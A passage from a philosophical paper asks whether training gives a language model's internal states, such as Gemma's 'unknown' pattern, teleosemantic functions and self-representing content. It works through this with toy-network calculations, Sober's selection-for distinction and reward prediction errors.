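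In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) call training a form of selection through learning that stabilises the roles of a model's internal states. However, they say that while it is widely accepted that models undergo something like learning, it is less clear that they undergo the relevant kind of selection. They fall back on the claim that models undergo it at least as much as other artefacts do, given the many choices that go into designing them.

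They also describe a "selection pressure" in pre-training towards states that track hidden facts behind the text. There are far more descriptions than situations, so a network that tracks the situation needs fewer parameters than one that memorises the descriptions. If that is correct, it explains why training tends to produce networks that track the situation. But the same explanation would apply to any method of finding efficient solutions, including working one out on paper as an engineer might. For pre-training, then, they again establish only stabilisation. Their case for selection is stronger in post-training, where people compare actual responses.

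### The same average path

There is a more formal way to connect the two processes. Suppose the weights in a large population follow a normal distribution with variance σ², and each network leaves offspring in proportion to e^(−βL), where β is the strength of selection. If the spread is so small that the loss is nearly a straight line across it, then after one round of selection

new average w = old average w − βσ² · ∂L/∂w.

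This is the rule for gradient descent with a step size of η = βσ². For example, a population of toy networks with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a β of 10 would move from an average v of 0 to about 0.05 in one generation, as the single trained network did. A finite population would also deviate randomly from this path, so evolution by small mutations behaves like gradient descent with added noise.

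Similarly, a single lineage can try one small random mutation at a time and keep it only if the loss falls. Its steps point in many directions but move down the gradient on average. One network at a time is therefore enough for selection, provided that the procedure actually produces variants and discards some of them.

The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, shows what the shared path leaves out. It divides the change in the average of any trait z into two parts:

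change in average z = Cov(f, z)/f̄ + E(f · Δz)/f̄.

Here f is the number of offspring an individual leaves, f̄ is the average of f, and Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring. The first term measures selection, since it is large when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term covers every change between parent and offspring. In the evolving population, the effects of mutations cancel out on average, so the improvement falls under the first term. When a single network is trained, there is no variation between individuals, so the first term is zero and the same improvement falls entirely under the second.

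One can recover the first term by treating the nearby weights in the gradient calculation as a population, but networks with those weights never existed. If engineers calculated what a thousand networks would become on average after one generation and set v to that value, the result would be the same as if evolution had occurred, but no network would have outlasted another. On a theory that requires differential retention, the calculation therefore confers no function.

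An account based on stabilisation can count the shared path as stronger evidence. Both processes are sensitive to how a change in the weight would affect the loss. If raising v had made refusals less likely, neither process would have raised it. Even so, the first gradient step does not give the connection a function on such an account. Because v was 0 then, the connection had no effects, and it grew because of the effects it would have. A new mutation in evolution has not yet done anything either, so in both cases any function has to come from what happens afterwards.

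### Where training chooses among variants

Some parts of real training do produce variants and choose among them.

| Process | What varies | What decides | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Organisms | Survival and reproduction | Descendants of the fitter organisms |
| Gradient step on a text | Nothing in the network | The computed gradient | The same network with altered weights |
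| Reinforcement learning | Outputs of one network | Reward | Weights that make rewarded outputs likelier |
| Choice of a checkpoint | Saved networks | Test scores | Copies of the best network |
| Search for a subnetwork | Connections with fixed random weights | Their contribution to performance | The connections that pass |

Reinforcement learning is the most important of these for chat models. Butlin contrasts it with supervised learning, in which the feedback specifies the correct output for each input. In reinforcement learning the system only gets a reward, which says how good its output was without saying what would have been better. It has to try things. A simple form of the rule is

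change in w = η · (R − b) · ∂ ln p(y)/∂w,

where y is the output the network happened to produce, p(y) is the probability it gave to that output, R is the reward and b is the average reward. Suppose a model answers a question about an unknown player four times. It declines twice, for a reward of 1 each, and makes something up twice, for a reward of 0. The average is 0.5, so the rule makes the refusals more likely and the inventions less likely. These are real variants, and their actual results decide between them.

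On Garson's theory, this kind of history can give a behaviour a function regardless of how the underlying changes occur. He argues that when reward reinforces drug-taking over a person's other behaviours, drug-taking acquires a function even if every change in the synapses is Hebbian construction. By the same reasoning, the model's refusals could acquire a function even though a gradient determines the changes to its weights. Garson says only that the structures behind a behaviour might share its functions.

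That gap matters here because the argument is about inner states. In the example the four answers start from the same question and the same weights, and the variation enters when the program draws the first word at random. Until then the network's activity is the same in all four cases. If a pattern signals that the player is unknown, it is equally active before a refusal and before an invention. The reward therefore selects among answers, but not between a network with the pattern and one without it. The gradient then adjusts the weights that produce and use the pattern, as it does in pre-training. (Later in each answer the activity does differ, because each new word becomes part of the input.)

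Preference tuning is a mixed case. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a method in which people compare two responses, and training makes the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. They think this selects internal states that help the model satisfy a norm such as factual accuracy. The comparison involves two actual responses, but if a different model wrote them, the network in training is learning from that model's trials rather than its own.

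Choosing a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, is selection in the ordinary sense. Developers may train several versions, test them, and continue from a copy of the best. The versions do vary in their inner states, since the networks differ throughout. But picking one network from sixteen supplies only four bits of information, which can explain very little about how two billion weights are arranged. Almost all of the structure in the chosen network came from the gradient steps before the choice.

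Engineers can leave a network's weights at their random starting values and search only for the connections worth keeping. This method is the closest match to selection in the brain, but most language models do not use it. It fits a slogan of the neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux, quoted by Garson: "To learn is to stabilize preestablished synaptic combinations, and to eliminate the surplus." The search may use gradients to score the connections. A process can therefore use gradients and still be selection, as long as it uses them to choose which of several existing things to keep.

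### Whether the account presupposes what it explains

A different objection would apply even if training were selection in the fullest sense. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that teleosemantics cannot explain how a system that represents nothing first comes to have representations. Wu agrees that natural selection involves no representation. But teleosemantics applies only to states that something downstream uses in the right way, and a system that uses its states as guiding representations already has the organisation whose first appearance needs explaining. Wu compares this to explaining the first replicator by appeal to genetic replication.

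According to Wu, asking where that organisation came from only postpones the problem, because any answer in the same terms will presuppose some earlier organisation of the same sort. Teleosemantics may still be right about what determines the content of states that already represent. Wu thinks it fails only as an explanation of how representation began, and raises a similar objection to Dretske's learning period.

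Gradient descent is a good test of this objection because its starting point is fully known. Suppose a unit has activation a and its outgoing weight v is 0, so nothing downstream uses it. By the chain rule, ∂L/∂a = δ · v = 0, so the first update does not change the weights that produce a. But ∂L/∂v = δ · a need not be zero, so the first update can change v. If it does, the second update can also change the weights that produce a. The state and its use therefore develop together, from a point at which the network used nothing as a guide, and the process can be described using only multiplication and addition.

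Wu could answer that this explains only a statistical encoding, a state that captures regularities in the training data. For Wu, a representation must also be able to fail by standards within the system's own organisation, and two gradient steps do not supply such standards. That may be true, but the second premise is about functions, and in the argument a function of informing is only a necessary condition for representation. The objection would block a further step from function to representation, which is not part of the argument.

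### What each account implies

Dretske's conditions fit gradient descent best. Averaged over a batch, the weight on an activation changes by −η times the average of a · δ, where η is the learning rate, a is the activation and δ is the error signal. When δ averages zero, the average of a · δ is the covariance of the activation with the error signal. A connection then grows or shrinks only to the extent that the activation correlates with something that affects the loss, which is very nearly what Dretske means by recruiting an indicator. Butlin agrees that AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions, and he counts this against Dretske's theory of agency because an image classifier is not an agent. That is not an objection to a theory of function. However, Dretske's indicator exists before learning recruits it, whereas gradient descent usually builds and recruits the indicator at the same time. Chat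 tuning in Gemma would be closer to Dretske's account if Ferrando and colleagues are right that it reused a pattern from the base model.

Training also satisfies Shea's clause about learning if it counts as learning from feedback. Butlin's description of AlexNet suggests that it does, since the network changes systematically in response to feedback and the changes improve its performance. Pre-training is a harder case because the text supplies the right answer without the network having to produce it first. But the network gives every possible word some probability, and each update raises the probability of the correct one. This resembles the near misses that Shea accepts when someone is learning to touch a target. The functions belong primarily to outputs, such as predicting a word or declining to answer. An inner state gains content by carrying information that the network uses to produce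 those outputs.

Garson's theory, as he states it, excludes artificial networks because it covers only biological populations. A defender who drops that restriction needs another way to exclude the rocks that shelter one another from the waves. If there is such a way, reinforcement learning can give functions to outputs, and connections can also acquire functions where they compete to reduce the same error and weight decay removes those that do not help. A connection that training strengthens without affecting any competing connection gets no new function, however much the change lowers the loss.

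Millikan's direct functions require copying, and a gradient update changes a network without copying it. The updated network is no more a copy of the previous version than a repainted wall is a descendant of its earlier coats. Repeated outputs in reinforcement learning are better candidates for copies, since they are like the rat's repeated lever presses. So are checkpoints that developers copy because of how they performed, though this copying accounts for little of what the gradient steps built.

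Her derived functions cover ordinary training more easily. Programmers have copied the software for gradient descent from project to project because earlier runs produced networks with a low loss. The software therefore has a direct function, which it normally performs by producing useful weights and activations. Like the chameleon's new colour pattern, a new state in a network then has a derived function as soon as it appears, whether the software selected the state or constructed it.

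This route depends on people, who copied the software because they wanted what it produced. That would be a problem for a theory of the most basic kind of representation, which cannot rest on anyone's intentions, but it is less of a problem if the question is only whether a network's states have functions. Garson's difficulty with the word form area also returns, because the software's function might be to lower the loss, to find correlations in text or to make products that people will pay for. Lowering the loss is the most natural choice, because the program computes the loss. But then the derived function of Gemma's "unknown" pattern is to help lower the loss, and the pattern could do that by carrying information about the network's recall or about how rare a name is.

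## Being selected for a property and merely having it

The argument's third premise is that gradient descent sometimes shapes a state because the state carries information about the network. If chat tuning built refusals on Gemma's "unknown" pattern, this could have lowered the loss because the pattern tracks failed recall or because it tracks rare names. Testing the premise requires determining which of these correlations explains the lower loss and which was merely present.

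### The sorting toy

The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this distinction with a child's toy, a closed tube containing balls of different sizes. The tube has several levels with holes in their floors, and the holes get smaller towards the bottom. Balls of the same size share a colour, and the smallest are green. Shaking the tube sends only the green balls to the bottom, because of their size and not their colour. There is selection *for* a property if it causes its bearers to succeed, and mere selection *of* a property if it only accompanies that cause. The toy therefore involves selection for smallness and selection of greenness.

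Painting the small balls red and the large ones green would confirm this, because the small balls would still reach the bottom.

Without this distinction, etiological theories would give an item too many functions. Hearts have always made a thumping sound as well as pumping blood, but only the pumping explains why there are hearts. Similarly, a network's states can carry information about the network because training selected for it, or only incidentally.

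Painting the balls cannot separate every pair of properties, though. "Small" and "narrow enough for the lowest holes" describe the same balls and the same cause. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) takes a similar case from Nicholas Shea. A frog snaps its tongue at little black flying things. This behavior has lasted because those things tended to be flies, or nutritious objects, so the frog fails if it catches a black speck that is neither. The history rules out "little black thing" as the description of success, but "fly" and "nutritious object" both remain possible.

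### One weight and four targets

The same question arises in a network small enough to work out by hand. Even if training is stabilisation through feedback rather than selection, we can still ask which property of a state caused the weights to change as they did.

Let s be an internal mode of the network that is +1 or −1 with equal chance. For example, it might be +1 when fact retrieval has succeeded and −1 when it has failed. A unit m copies s exactly, so it carries one full bit of self-information, enough to settle a yes-or-no question with even odds. The output is w times m, and the loss is half the squared error against a target t:

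L = ½(wm − t)².

The gradient on w is (wm − t)m. Since m² is always 1, its average over many examples is

w − E[tm],

where E[tm] is the average of t times m. If t is also always +1 or −1, this is the share of examples on which t and m agree minus the share on which they disagree. With a step size of 0.1, an average update moves w a tenth of the way towards E[tm].

What happens to w depends on what sets the target:

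| What sets the target | E[tm] | First three values of w after 0 | Limit of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internal mode s | 1 | 0.1, 0.19, 0.271 | 1 |
| A coin toss unrelated to s | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| An outside feature x that s always matches | 1 | 0.1, 0.19, 0.271 | 1 |
| An outside feature x that s matches 90 per cent of the time | 0.8 | 0.08, 0.152, 0.217 | 0.8 |

If s itself sets the target, w rises because m covaries with s. The information m carries about the network then helps explain why training changed the network as it did, so training selected for that information.

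If a coin toss sets the target, training does not push w away from 0. If w had started at 0.5, the updates would have reduced it to 0.45, then 0.405, and so on towards 0. Throughout, m would still copy s exactly, so a researcher could read s from m as accurately at the end of training as at the beginning, but this self-information is incidental. How accurately a researcher can read information from a state therefore does not show whether training ever rewarded that information.

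The outside feature creates a harder problem. If s always matches x, every update is the same whether s or x sets the target. Someone with the finished network and a complete list of its updates could not tell which one had set it.

If the match is 90 per cent, E[tm] is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. The update pulls w towards 1 on nine examples in ten and towards −1 on the rest. Those exceptions are some evidence that the target followed something other than s.

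### How a producer gets its shape

In these examples m copies s by stipulation, but in a real network training also shapes the parts that produce a state. Suppose then that m is u times s, where u is a second weight. The average gradient on u is

w(wu − E[ts]).

The gradient for the producer's weight is zero whenever the consumer's weight, w, is zero, because training shapes the producer of a state only through a consumer that already uses that state. If both weights start at exactly 0, training never changes either one.

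The same formula shows how incidental self-information can survive. Suppose a coin toss sets the target, u starts at 1 and w starts at 0.5. The output now only adds error, so training shrinks both weights. But as w approaches 0, so does the gradient on u, and u settles at about 0.86. The unit m is then always 0.86 or −0.86, and its sign still reveals s without error. This information lasts because the output no longer depends on it. Weight decay would slowly erase it, unless the same weights also did something useful.

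Finding that a state has carried self-information throughout training is therefore weak evidence that carrying it is the state's function. The evidence would be stronger if a consumer came to use the state and the producer then became more accurate. Even then, the improvement might have come from information about x rather than about s.

### The counterfactual test

The updates in the table depend on a single property of m, its covariance with the target. We can tell from them that this covariance helped, but not whether the relevant term was a state of the network or a feature of the world. Finding out which it was requires a counterfactual test, like the paint in the ball example: would training have gone differently if m had not covaried with s, all else being equal?

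The test's answer is no when a coin toss sets the target, since w would have approached 0 anyway, and yes when s sets the target, since w would have stayed at 0. The test therefore correctly classifies the self-information as incidental in the first history and trained-for in the second.

When x sets the target, the answer depends on what "all else" includes. The unit m matches x only by copying s. If we scramble the connection from s to m, m stops matching both s and x, and w stays at 0. On this reading, m passes the test, and its self-information is trained-for.

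But we could also scramble the connection from s to m while giving m some other route to x. Then m would match x but not s, and w would rise to 1 as before. If m instead kept copying s but s no longer matched x, w would stay at 0. On this stricter reading, s mattered only as a source of information about x.

The stricter reading follows the paint example, which changes one property while keeping the other fixed. It also relies on a real difference between the histories, since the training program computes the loss from s in one and from x in the other. An etiological function depends on causes, so it may differ between two histories even when the updates are identical. This question is separate from what an observer can reconstruct from the weights.

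One reason to favour the looser reading is that the network had no other route to x. In its actual history, m helped by carrying information about s, and a network that got x from elsewhere would be a different network. One could give m the function of informing about s, about x, or about s as a means to x. Dretske's magnetic bacteria present the same choice, since their magnets led them to oxygen-free mud by indicating magnetic north. The counterfactual test establishes which dependencies held, but deciding which of them matters still requires a theory of content.

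When s and x sometimes differ, training may favour one over the other. In the earlier example, where s matches x 90 per cent of the time, we can add a second unit that copies x directly and has its own weight v. Both w and v start at 0 and rise at first, because both units predict the target fairly well. After about 13 steps w reaches roughly 0.35, and then it falls back towards 0 while v approaches 1. The network stops relying on s because the second unit predicts the target better. If s had matched x perfectly, the two weights would have risen together and stopped at 0.5 each.

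So it matters whether the training data contained examples on which the candidates differed, and whether the network had or could build a separate state for each. A dispute about what language models represent depends on the same two conditions.

### What predicting text selects for

That dispute is about words and the world. Text about Poland covaries with facts about Poland, so a state that tracks one will usually track the other. But during pre-training, the target is always the next token.

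Coelho Mollo and Millière think that pre-training can nevertheless give some states the function of tracking the world. They distinguish a proximate function, predicting the next token, from an ultimate one, tracking whatever the text depends on, which may help with prediction. They support this with the mathematical result that minimising next-token prediction loss is equivalent to finding the most efficient compression of the text. If a simple hidden process generated the text, the most efficient compression will reflect that process.

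Coelho Mollo and Millière's best example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. Researchers found directions in its activity that encode each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" refers to the player whose turn it is, not to the network. When they changed the activity to encode a tile as "mine" instead of "yours", the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states acquired the function of carrying information about the board.

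The flipped tiles show that later parts of the network use these states, so the counterpart of w is not zero, but they don't show that the board was the relevant term. Given the rules, an accurate transcript determines the position of every piece, so a state that tracks the board also tracks a property of the written moves. The board and that property always match, just as s and x did.

Faulty transcripts could separate tracking the board from tracking the written moves. Suppose a scribe sometimes writes down the wrong square, but the players carry on from the real position. Later moves in the transcript then depend on the real board, so a state that corrected for the scribe's errors would predict them better than one that followed the written moves. With enough such errors, training would favour a state that tracks the board over one that tracks the transcript. Ordinary text is similar,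 since people misreport things and the world still affects what others write.

Ordinary text also lacks the explicit rules and fixed set of pieces that make a game easy to reconstruct. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this, and they expect pre-training to produce states about the world only in limited domains. In a later Brains Blog post about the paper, they call this part of their argument more tentative than the part about fine-tuning.

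Williams denies that truth drives the updates in pre-training at all. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears of it. A model that completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" now gives a false answer, but "Warsaw" is still the most likely next word in what people write, so pre-training would still reward it. Williams concludes that a purely pre-trained model's task is to produce probable text, and that it can succeed at this even when the text is false.

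This settles what counts as success for the output, but not what the inner states represent. Williams considers a model that has to imitate someone with a poor grasp of geography. The model might start from the true pairs of countries and capitals and then change the correct answer to a wrong one. A structure that matched the real world would then help it produce probable text, even though the text was false. Or the model might instead rely directly on how often the words occur together, and its match with real geography would be a side effect. In this second case, in Sober's terms, there would be selection for a match with the word statistics and only selection of a match with the world.

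Williams proposes an experiment to find out which of these is correct. Researchers would alter a layer's geometry to fit the true country–capital relations more closely, separately alter it to fit the word statistics more closely, and compare the effects on performance. For a purely pre-trained model, performance means how probable its outputs are, not how true. The experiment needs cases where truth and word statistics differ, such as Australia, which people probably mention more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra.

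Existing experiments cover part of this. In one that Williams describes, a model answered questions about capitals by adding a vector (a list of numbers) to its activity. When researchers added the same vector during a prompt about China, the model produced "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, but where it worked, it showed that later processing depends on this relation between activations.

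Chen and colleagues (2023) found directions in two models' activity that corresponded to latitude and longitude. When they pushed the activity for a city away from its correct coordinates, the models became much worse at naming the country it was in. Pushing it towards the correct coordinates helped only slightly. Williams notes that both models were purely pre-trained, so the researchers should have scored the answers by probability rather than truth. They also did not test a rival structure based on word statistics. Their experiment therefore shows that the models use the states, but not why the states are useful.

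Even the full experiment would test the finished network, while an etiological function depends on the network's training history. A network might start using a state for one reason and later use it for another. Repeating the comparison on checkpoints from different stages of training would give better evidence about that history.

Others hold that pre-trained states represent only text. Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies a theory of Millikan's kind to word embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to encode words. Mallory classes them as "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's term for representations that both describe how things are and direct what to do. On this account, they describe the contexts in which words appear. In an earlier talk at Umeå University, Mallory's main example was Word2Vec, a 2013 algorithm with no attention heads and no fine-tuning.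 The textual reading fits such a system well because its training consists of fitting words to their contexts.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, extends this conclusion to large language models. It argues that the activation vectors and features of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics (which words appear together).

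This avoids having to explain how a text-only process could select for facts beyond the text. But the board state in Othello-GPT changes after every move, while the co-occurrence statistics of the training transcripts stay the same. The position changes, and so do the probabilities of possible next moves given the moves so far. A defender of the textual reading should therefore say that the state represents something about the present sequence of words. That is more plausible, but it makes the content harder to distinguish from the position on the board.

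### What human approval selects for

Post-training seems to select more clearly for states that track the world. If people prefer accurate answers, then training favours states that help the model produce them. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a model that sometimes makes things up can still have states with the function of tracking facts, provided that training favoured those states because they carried that information. They make a similar case for helpfulness, since whether advice helps someone depends on more than its wording.

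Williams agrees with them on this point. When people judge answers for being helpful, honest and harmless, training selects against inappropriate answers because they are inappropriate. Truth is then no longer just something that probable text tends to have. If Poland moved its capital, a model that kept answering "Warsaw" could lose reward, as long as the judges knew about the move.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, accepts that a model can have the necessary causal link to the world through other people's language, since people often depend on such links themselves. But he questions whether the function that training produces is about the world. In a passage that Coelho Mollo and Millière quote, he finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" such as fine-tuning should make the difference between having meaning and lacking it, because fine-tuning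 is not what makes the models impressive.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that some simple animals have meaningful internal states, while a complex system could produce impressive outputs without any. The toy network supports their general point, because a small change in training can decide which covariance matters. Suppose s matches the word statistics perfectly and the facts 90 per cent of the time. Changing the target from the word statistics to the facts moves the limit of w only from 1 to 0.8, but it changes what counts as an error on one example in ten. The small shift in w also shows that a finished network might reveal little about the change.

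A more serious problem is that the facts do not affect the updates directly. In the procedure that Williams describes, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers those people prefer. The developers then use the reward model's scores to train the language model. A fact therefore influences an update through a person's belief, that person's choice, and a score.

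Suppose, for illustration, that each of these matches the one before it 90 per cent of the time and that the errors are independent. A state that matched the facts perfectly would then have an average product with the score of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. The average would be 0.64 for a state that matched people's beliefs and 1 for a state that matched the score itself. If the network had a separate state for each, training would favour the one that matched the score.

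*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* similarly concludes that fine-tuning redirects representation towards human beliefs, as people express them in texts and annotations. The stricter counterfactual test supports this over the claim that fine-tuning directs representation towards the facts, because training would have gone the same way if the facts had changed and everyone's beliefs had stayed the same.

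But the same test applies to beliefs. If people's beliefs had changed and the reward model's scores had stayed the same, training would also have gone the same way. Anyone who traces the scores back to people's beliefs needs a reason to stop there and not continue to the facts behind those beliefs. Learning in animals raises the same difficulty. Butlin's bird learns to peck at red pellets because they are palatable, and it would have learned the same thing if they had tasted just as good without being nutritious. A rule that always chose the nearest cause of reward would imply that much of what animals learn to represent is taste and smell.

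Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, raises a different objection to the argument. He grants that training involves genuine selection, but asks "selection against what?" A frog's states are about things in the world, such as flies, and they are also tested against the world, because a frog that misses flies goes hungry. Next-token prediction retains states that model regularities in text, and tuning on human feedback retains outputs that people approve of. In both cases the test is whether the model's language is adequate, and the model has contact with the world only through the people who judge that language.

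Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. If the fly disappears, the frog's detector stops responding. A language model has no such link to fires, although past fires are among the remote causes of its weights. He imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. Their language soon changes, because "outside" now means a lethal near-vacuum. The model keeps suggesting a step outside for fresh air until it is trained on new text from Mars.

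The Mars example shows that the model can't correct itself, not that its states have no content. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds 2026) argues that having content does not guarantee being able to detect and repair new errors. A settler whose beliefs about Earth were years out of date would still have beliefs about Earth. Cojocariu could answer that the settler's beliefs rest on earlier encounters with the world, while the model never had any. That is a reason to treat the cases differently, but it comes from his view that contact with the world requires experience of it. The teleosemantic theories he criticises do not include that requirement.

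Coelho Mollo and Millière note that people also learn about quarks and ancient cities through books and instruments. But they acknowledge that language models differ substantially from biological organisms in depending entirely on such intermediaries.

### When the target is inside the network

Much of this dispute concerns causal distance. The states of a text-only model are separated from the world by the words of the people who wrote its training data. But if a unit m computes its value from a state s in the same network, changing s changes m within the same pass, with no text in between. Cojocariu finds the same kind of coupling in the frog. Causal contact is the difficult part of the case that a model represents Poland, but it is easy to establish when the target is internal.

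It is difficult to find a standard of success. In pre-training, the correct next token usually comes from a text that someone else wrote, often before the network existed. The network's internal mode cannot have affected that token. If s covaries with it, that is only because s depends on the words so far. An outside feature therefore always sets the target in this kind of pre-training, and the simple history in which s itself sets it does not occur.

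Ordinary preference tuning does not provide the missing standard either, because the people who compare answers see what the model wrote, not its activations. They may prefer "I don't know who that is" to an invented biography because the biography is false, without knowing whether retrieval failed inside the model. If the training program instead computed the target from the network's own states or abilities, success could depend directly on s.

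But a network can need information about itself to hit an outside target. Suppose that s always matches the outside feature x on half the inputs and is unrelated to x on the other half. In the retrieval example, these halves would be the names on which retrieval works and the names on which it produces noise. With a single weight w on m, the network does best by setting w to 0.5, which gives an average loss of 0.375.

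Now suppose the network also has a unit c that is 1 when s is reliable and 0 when it is not, and the output is w times c times m. Training takes w to 1, and the average loss falls to 0.25. The network uses s when s is reliable and otherwise outputs 0. The network is trained only to predict the outside feature, not to report on itself, but c lowers the loss because it carries information about how well another part of the network is working.

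The counterfactual test gives a more favourable result here than it did for m. Suppose that retrieval fails mainly on rare names, so that c covaries with rarity as well as with reliability. If retrieval had instead worked on rare names and failed on common ones, a unit that tracked rarity would have turned retrieval off where it worked, and training would have moved the network away from using the unit that way. Tracking rarity helped only because retrieval was unreliable on rare names. The relevant term is therefore at least partly a fact about the network: whether what it retrieves for the current input matches the world.

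Pre-training could satisfy the third premise in this way, although the example shows only that this is possible. If rarity and failed retrieval always went together, a unit that computed rarity from the text would receive the same updates as one that monitored retrieval, and someone could still argue that its function was to inform about rarity as a means to reliability. A network might also track some mixture of the two that has no everyday name. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that the contents of a model's states are partly or wholly "alien", because its training history is so unlike ours.

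For Gemma, the useful cases are rare names that the model can recall and common names that it can't. Ferrando and colleagues sorted names only by whether the model could answer, which does not separate recall from rarity. Separating them would require testing how the "unknown" pattern behaves on these exceptions, and whether it came to follow recall more closely during training. If the training data contained enough exceptions, following recall would have lowered the loss more than following rarity.

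## What it takes for a state to represent the system it belongs to

If training made Gemma's "unknown" pattern follow failed recall more closely than rarity, the pattern could have the function of carrying information about the network. But that information would be about the components that retrieve facts, not about the pattern itself. Some theories of self-representation require a state to represent itself as well. Whether a history of selection could produce such a state depends on what "self-directed" means.

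### Four things a self-directed state can be about

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the target of a representation on a given occasion from its content. Suppose you glimpse crumpled paper blowing down a street and see it as a cat. The target is the paper and the content is *cat*, so you are wrong. A self-directed state can have any of four targets:

| Target | Example in a language model | How the state could be wrong |
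|---|---|---|
| The very same state | The "unknown" pattern carries the information that the "unknown" pattern is active | It cannot be wrong about this |
| Another current state | The pattern informs about whether the network is retrieving facts for the same name | Retrieval works after all |
| An earlier state | Partway through an answer, an attention head reads how active the pattern was at the name | The head reads the activity at a different name |
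| The system as a whole | A state makes the model decline long multiplications because it usually gets them wrong | Further training has improved its arithmetic |

A state can carry information about the whole system only if the system varies. Suppose a trained model with fixed weights gets 10 per cent of long multiplications right. Within that model, this fact has a probability of 1 whatever the activations are, so no activation can change that probability. An activation can carry information about the model's overall ability only across cases where that ability differs, such as different stages of training.

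When the target is the very same state, the information is always there. This leads to an argument that no history could select for it:

1. A property can be selected for only if there are variants that differ in it.
2. Every state carries complete information about itself.
3. Variants of a state therefore never differ in whether they carry complete information about themselves.
4. So no state can be selected for carrying information about itself.

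The Price equation supports the first premise, since its selection term is zero when individuals do not vary in the trait. The second premise follows from the definition of information, since a state's presence leaves no uncertainty about whether it is present (P(A | A) = 1).

The argument applies even if training isn't selection in the strict sense. A state carries complete information about itself whatever the weights are, so this information can't explain why a gradient step favoured one weight value over another. Training could still favour a state's carrying information about a different state or part of the network, or a consumer's way of using a state.

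### Testing the argument

Traits may often keep their functions after they stop varying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal on which a trait that has not varied for a time keeps its function if it is still adaptive. That proposal extends a function the trait already had from earlier selection. It does not apply to a state's complete information about itself, which has never varied and therefore has no earlier function to extend.

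Every state carries information about itself, whether or not the state is useful, so this information can't explain why training favoured a particular state. Training favoured the state for whatever it did to lower the loss, and the information only accompanied that. This answers a better objection, which is that selection can compare networks that have the state with networks that lack it, and only the former contain the state's information about itself.

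The amount of information also varies when we measure it in bits. A unit stuck at one value carries zero bits about itself, and a unit with four equally likely values carries two. A larger range of values usually helps because it lets the unit match more conditions elsewhere, but variability is sometimes useful in itself. A network that plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who learns its habits does best by choosing each move a third of the time. The state that determines its move then has an entropy of about 1.58 bits, so it carries that much information about itself.

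In that case, training selected for variability. The network won because its opponent could not predict it, and it did not use the state to find out about that same state. Redescribing this as selection for self-information therefore adds nothing to the explanation and gives the state no content that could be false.

The second premise is true only of a state's occurrence and its value. Other facts about a state, including what caused it and how reliable it is, depend on its relations to other things. The sentence "This sentence has six words" is about itself and is wrong, because it has five words.

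A small network can show how training might favour information of this further kind. Suppose one activation, a, classifies titles. It is positive for films and negative for songs, and the network gives "film" the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a)).

The sign of *a* is right for 90 per cent of well-known titles and 55 per cent of obscure ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Under the same logarithmic loss as in pre-training, the average loss is lowest when the size of *a* is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, for well-known titles and ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, for obscure ones. That average is about 0.51. If *a* had the same signs but one fixed size, the average loss would be at least about 0.59.

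Training therefore favours an activation whose size indicates how reliable its sign is. (One could still say that the size indicates how obscure the title is, which is the same difficulty as with recall and rarity.) So the argument needs a narrower conclusion, that no state can be selected for carrying information about its own occurrence or value, though a state might be selected for carrying information about some further fact about itself. Even then, one aspect of the activation carries information about another.

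### What consumers add

A defender of strict self-representation can also reply that the same information can have different consumers. One component might respond to the "unknown" pattern by making the network decline to answer, and another by weakening the pattern whenever it gets too strong. Training could favour the second component because of how it responds to the pattern itself, and the component could then have the function of regulating the pattern.

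This reply works for functions, since there are real alternatives for training to favour, but it does less to explain how the pattern could misrepresent itself. If the component reads the pattern directly, the pattern can't mislead it about whether the pattern is active. If noise corrupts the signal, the component can respond wrongly, but the corrupted signal is a different state from the pattern. To allow for error, a theory has to distinguish the state from what it represents or give the state a content that goes beyond "this state is occurring". Four philosophical accounts offer ways to do this.

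### Prediction errors about stored expectations

Shea (2012), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, observes that people often think of metarepresentation, the representation of representations, as a particularly sophisticated achievement. He argues that a signal in a simple learning process does it. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* gives the usual formula for this signal, the reward prediction error:

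δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ.

Here rₜ is the reward received at time t, and Vₜ is the stored estimate of the total reward to expect from that point on. The next estimate, Vₜ₊₁, covers the reward still to come, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The signal then changes the estimate:

new Vₜ = Vₜ + αδₜ,

where α is the learning rate.

Suppose the reward is 1 and no more will follow. If the stored estimate is 0.6, the error is 0.4, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate rises to 0.64. If the estimate is 1.5, the error is −0.5, and the estimate falls to 1.45. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* points out that the same reward can produce a positive or a negative error, depending on the prediction.

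Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found a signal of this kind in monkeys that had learned to expect a squirt of juice about a second after a cue. Neurons that release dopamine fired more when juice arrived without the cue. When the cue came first, they fired more at the cue and did not respond to the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped at the moment it was due. So the neurons were not simply responding to reward.

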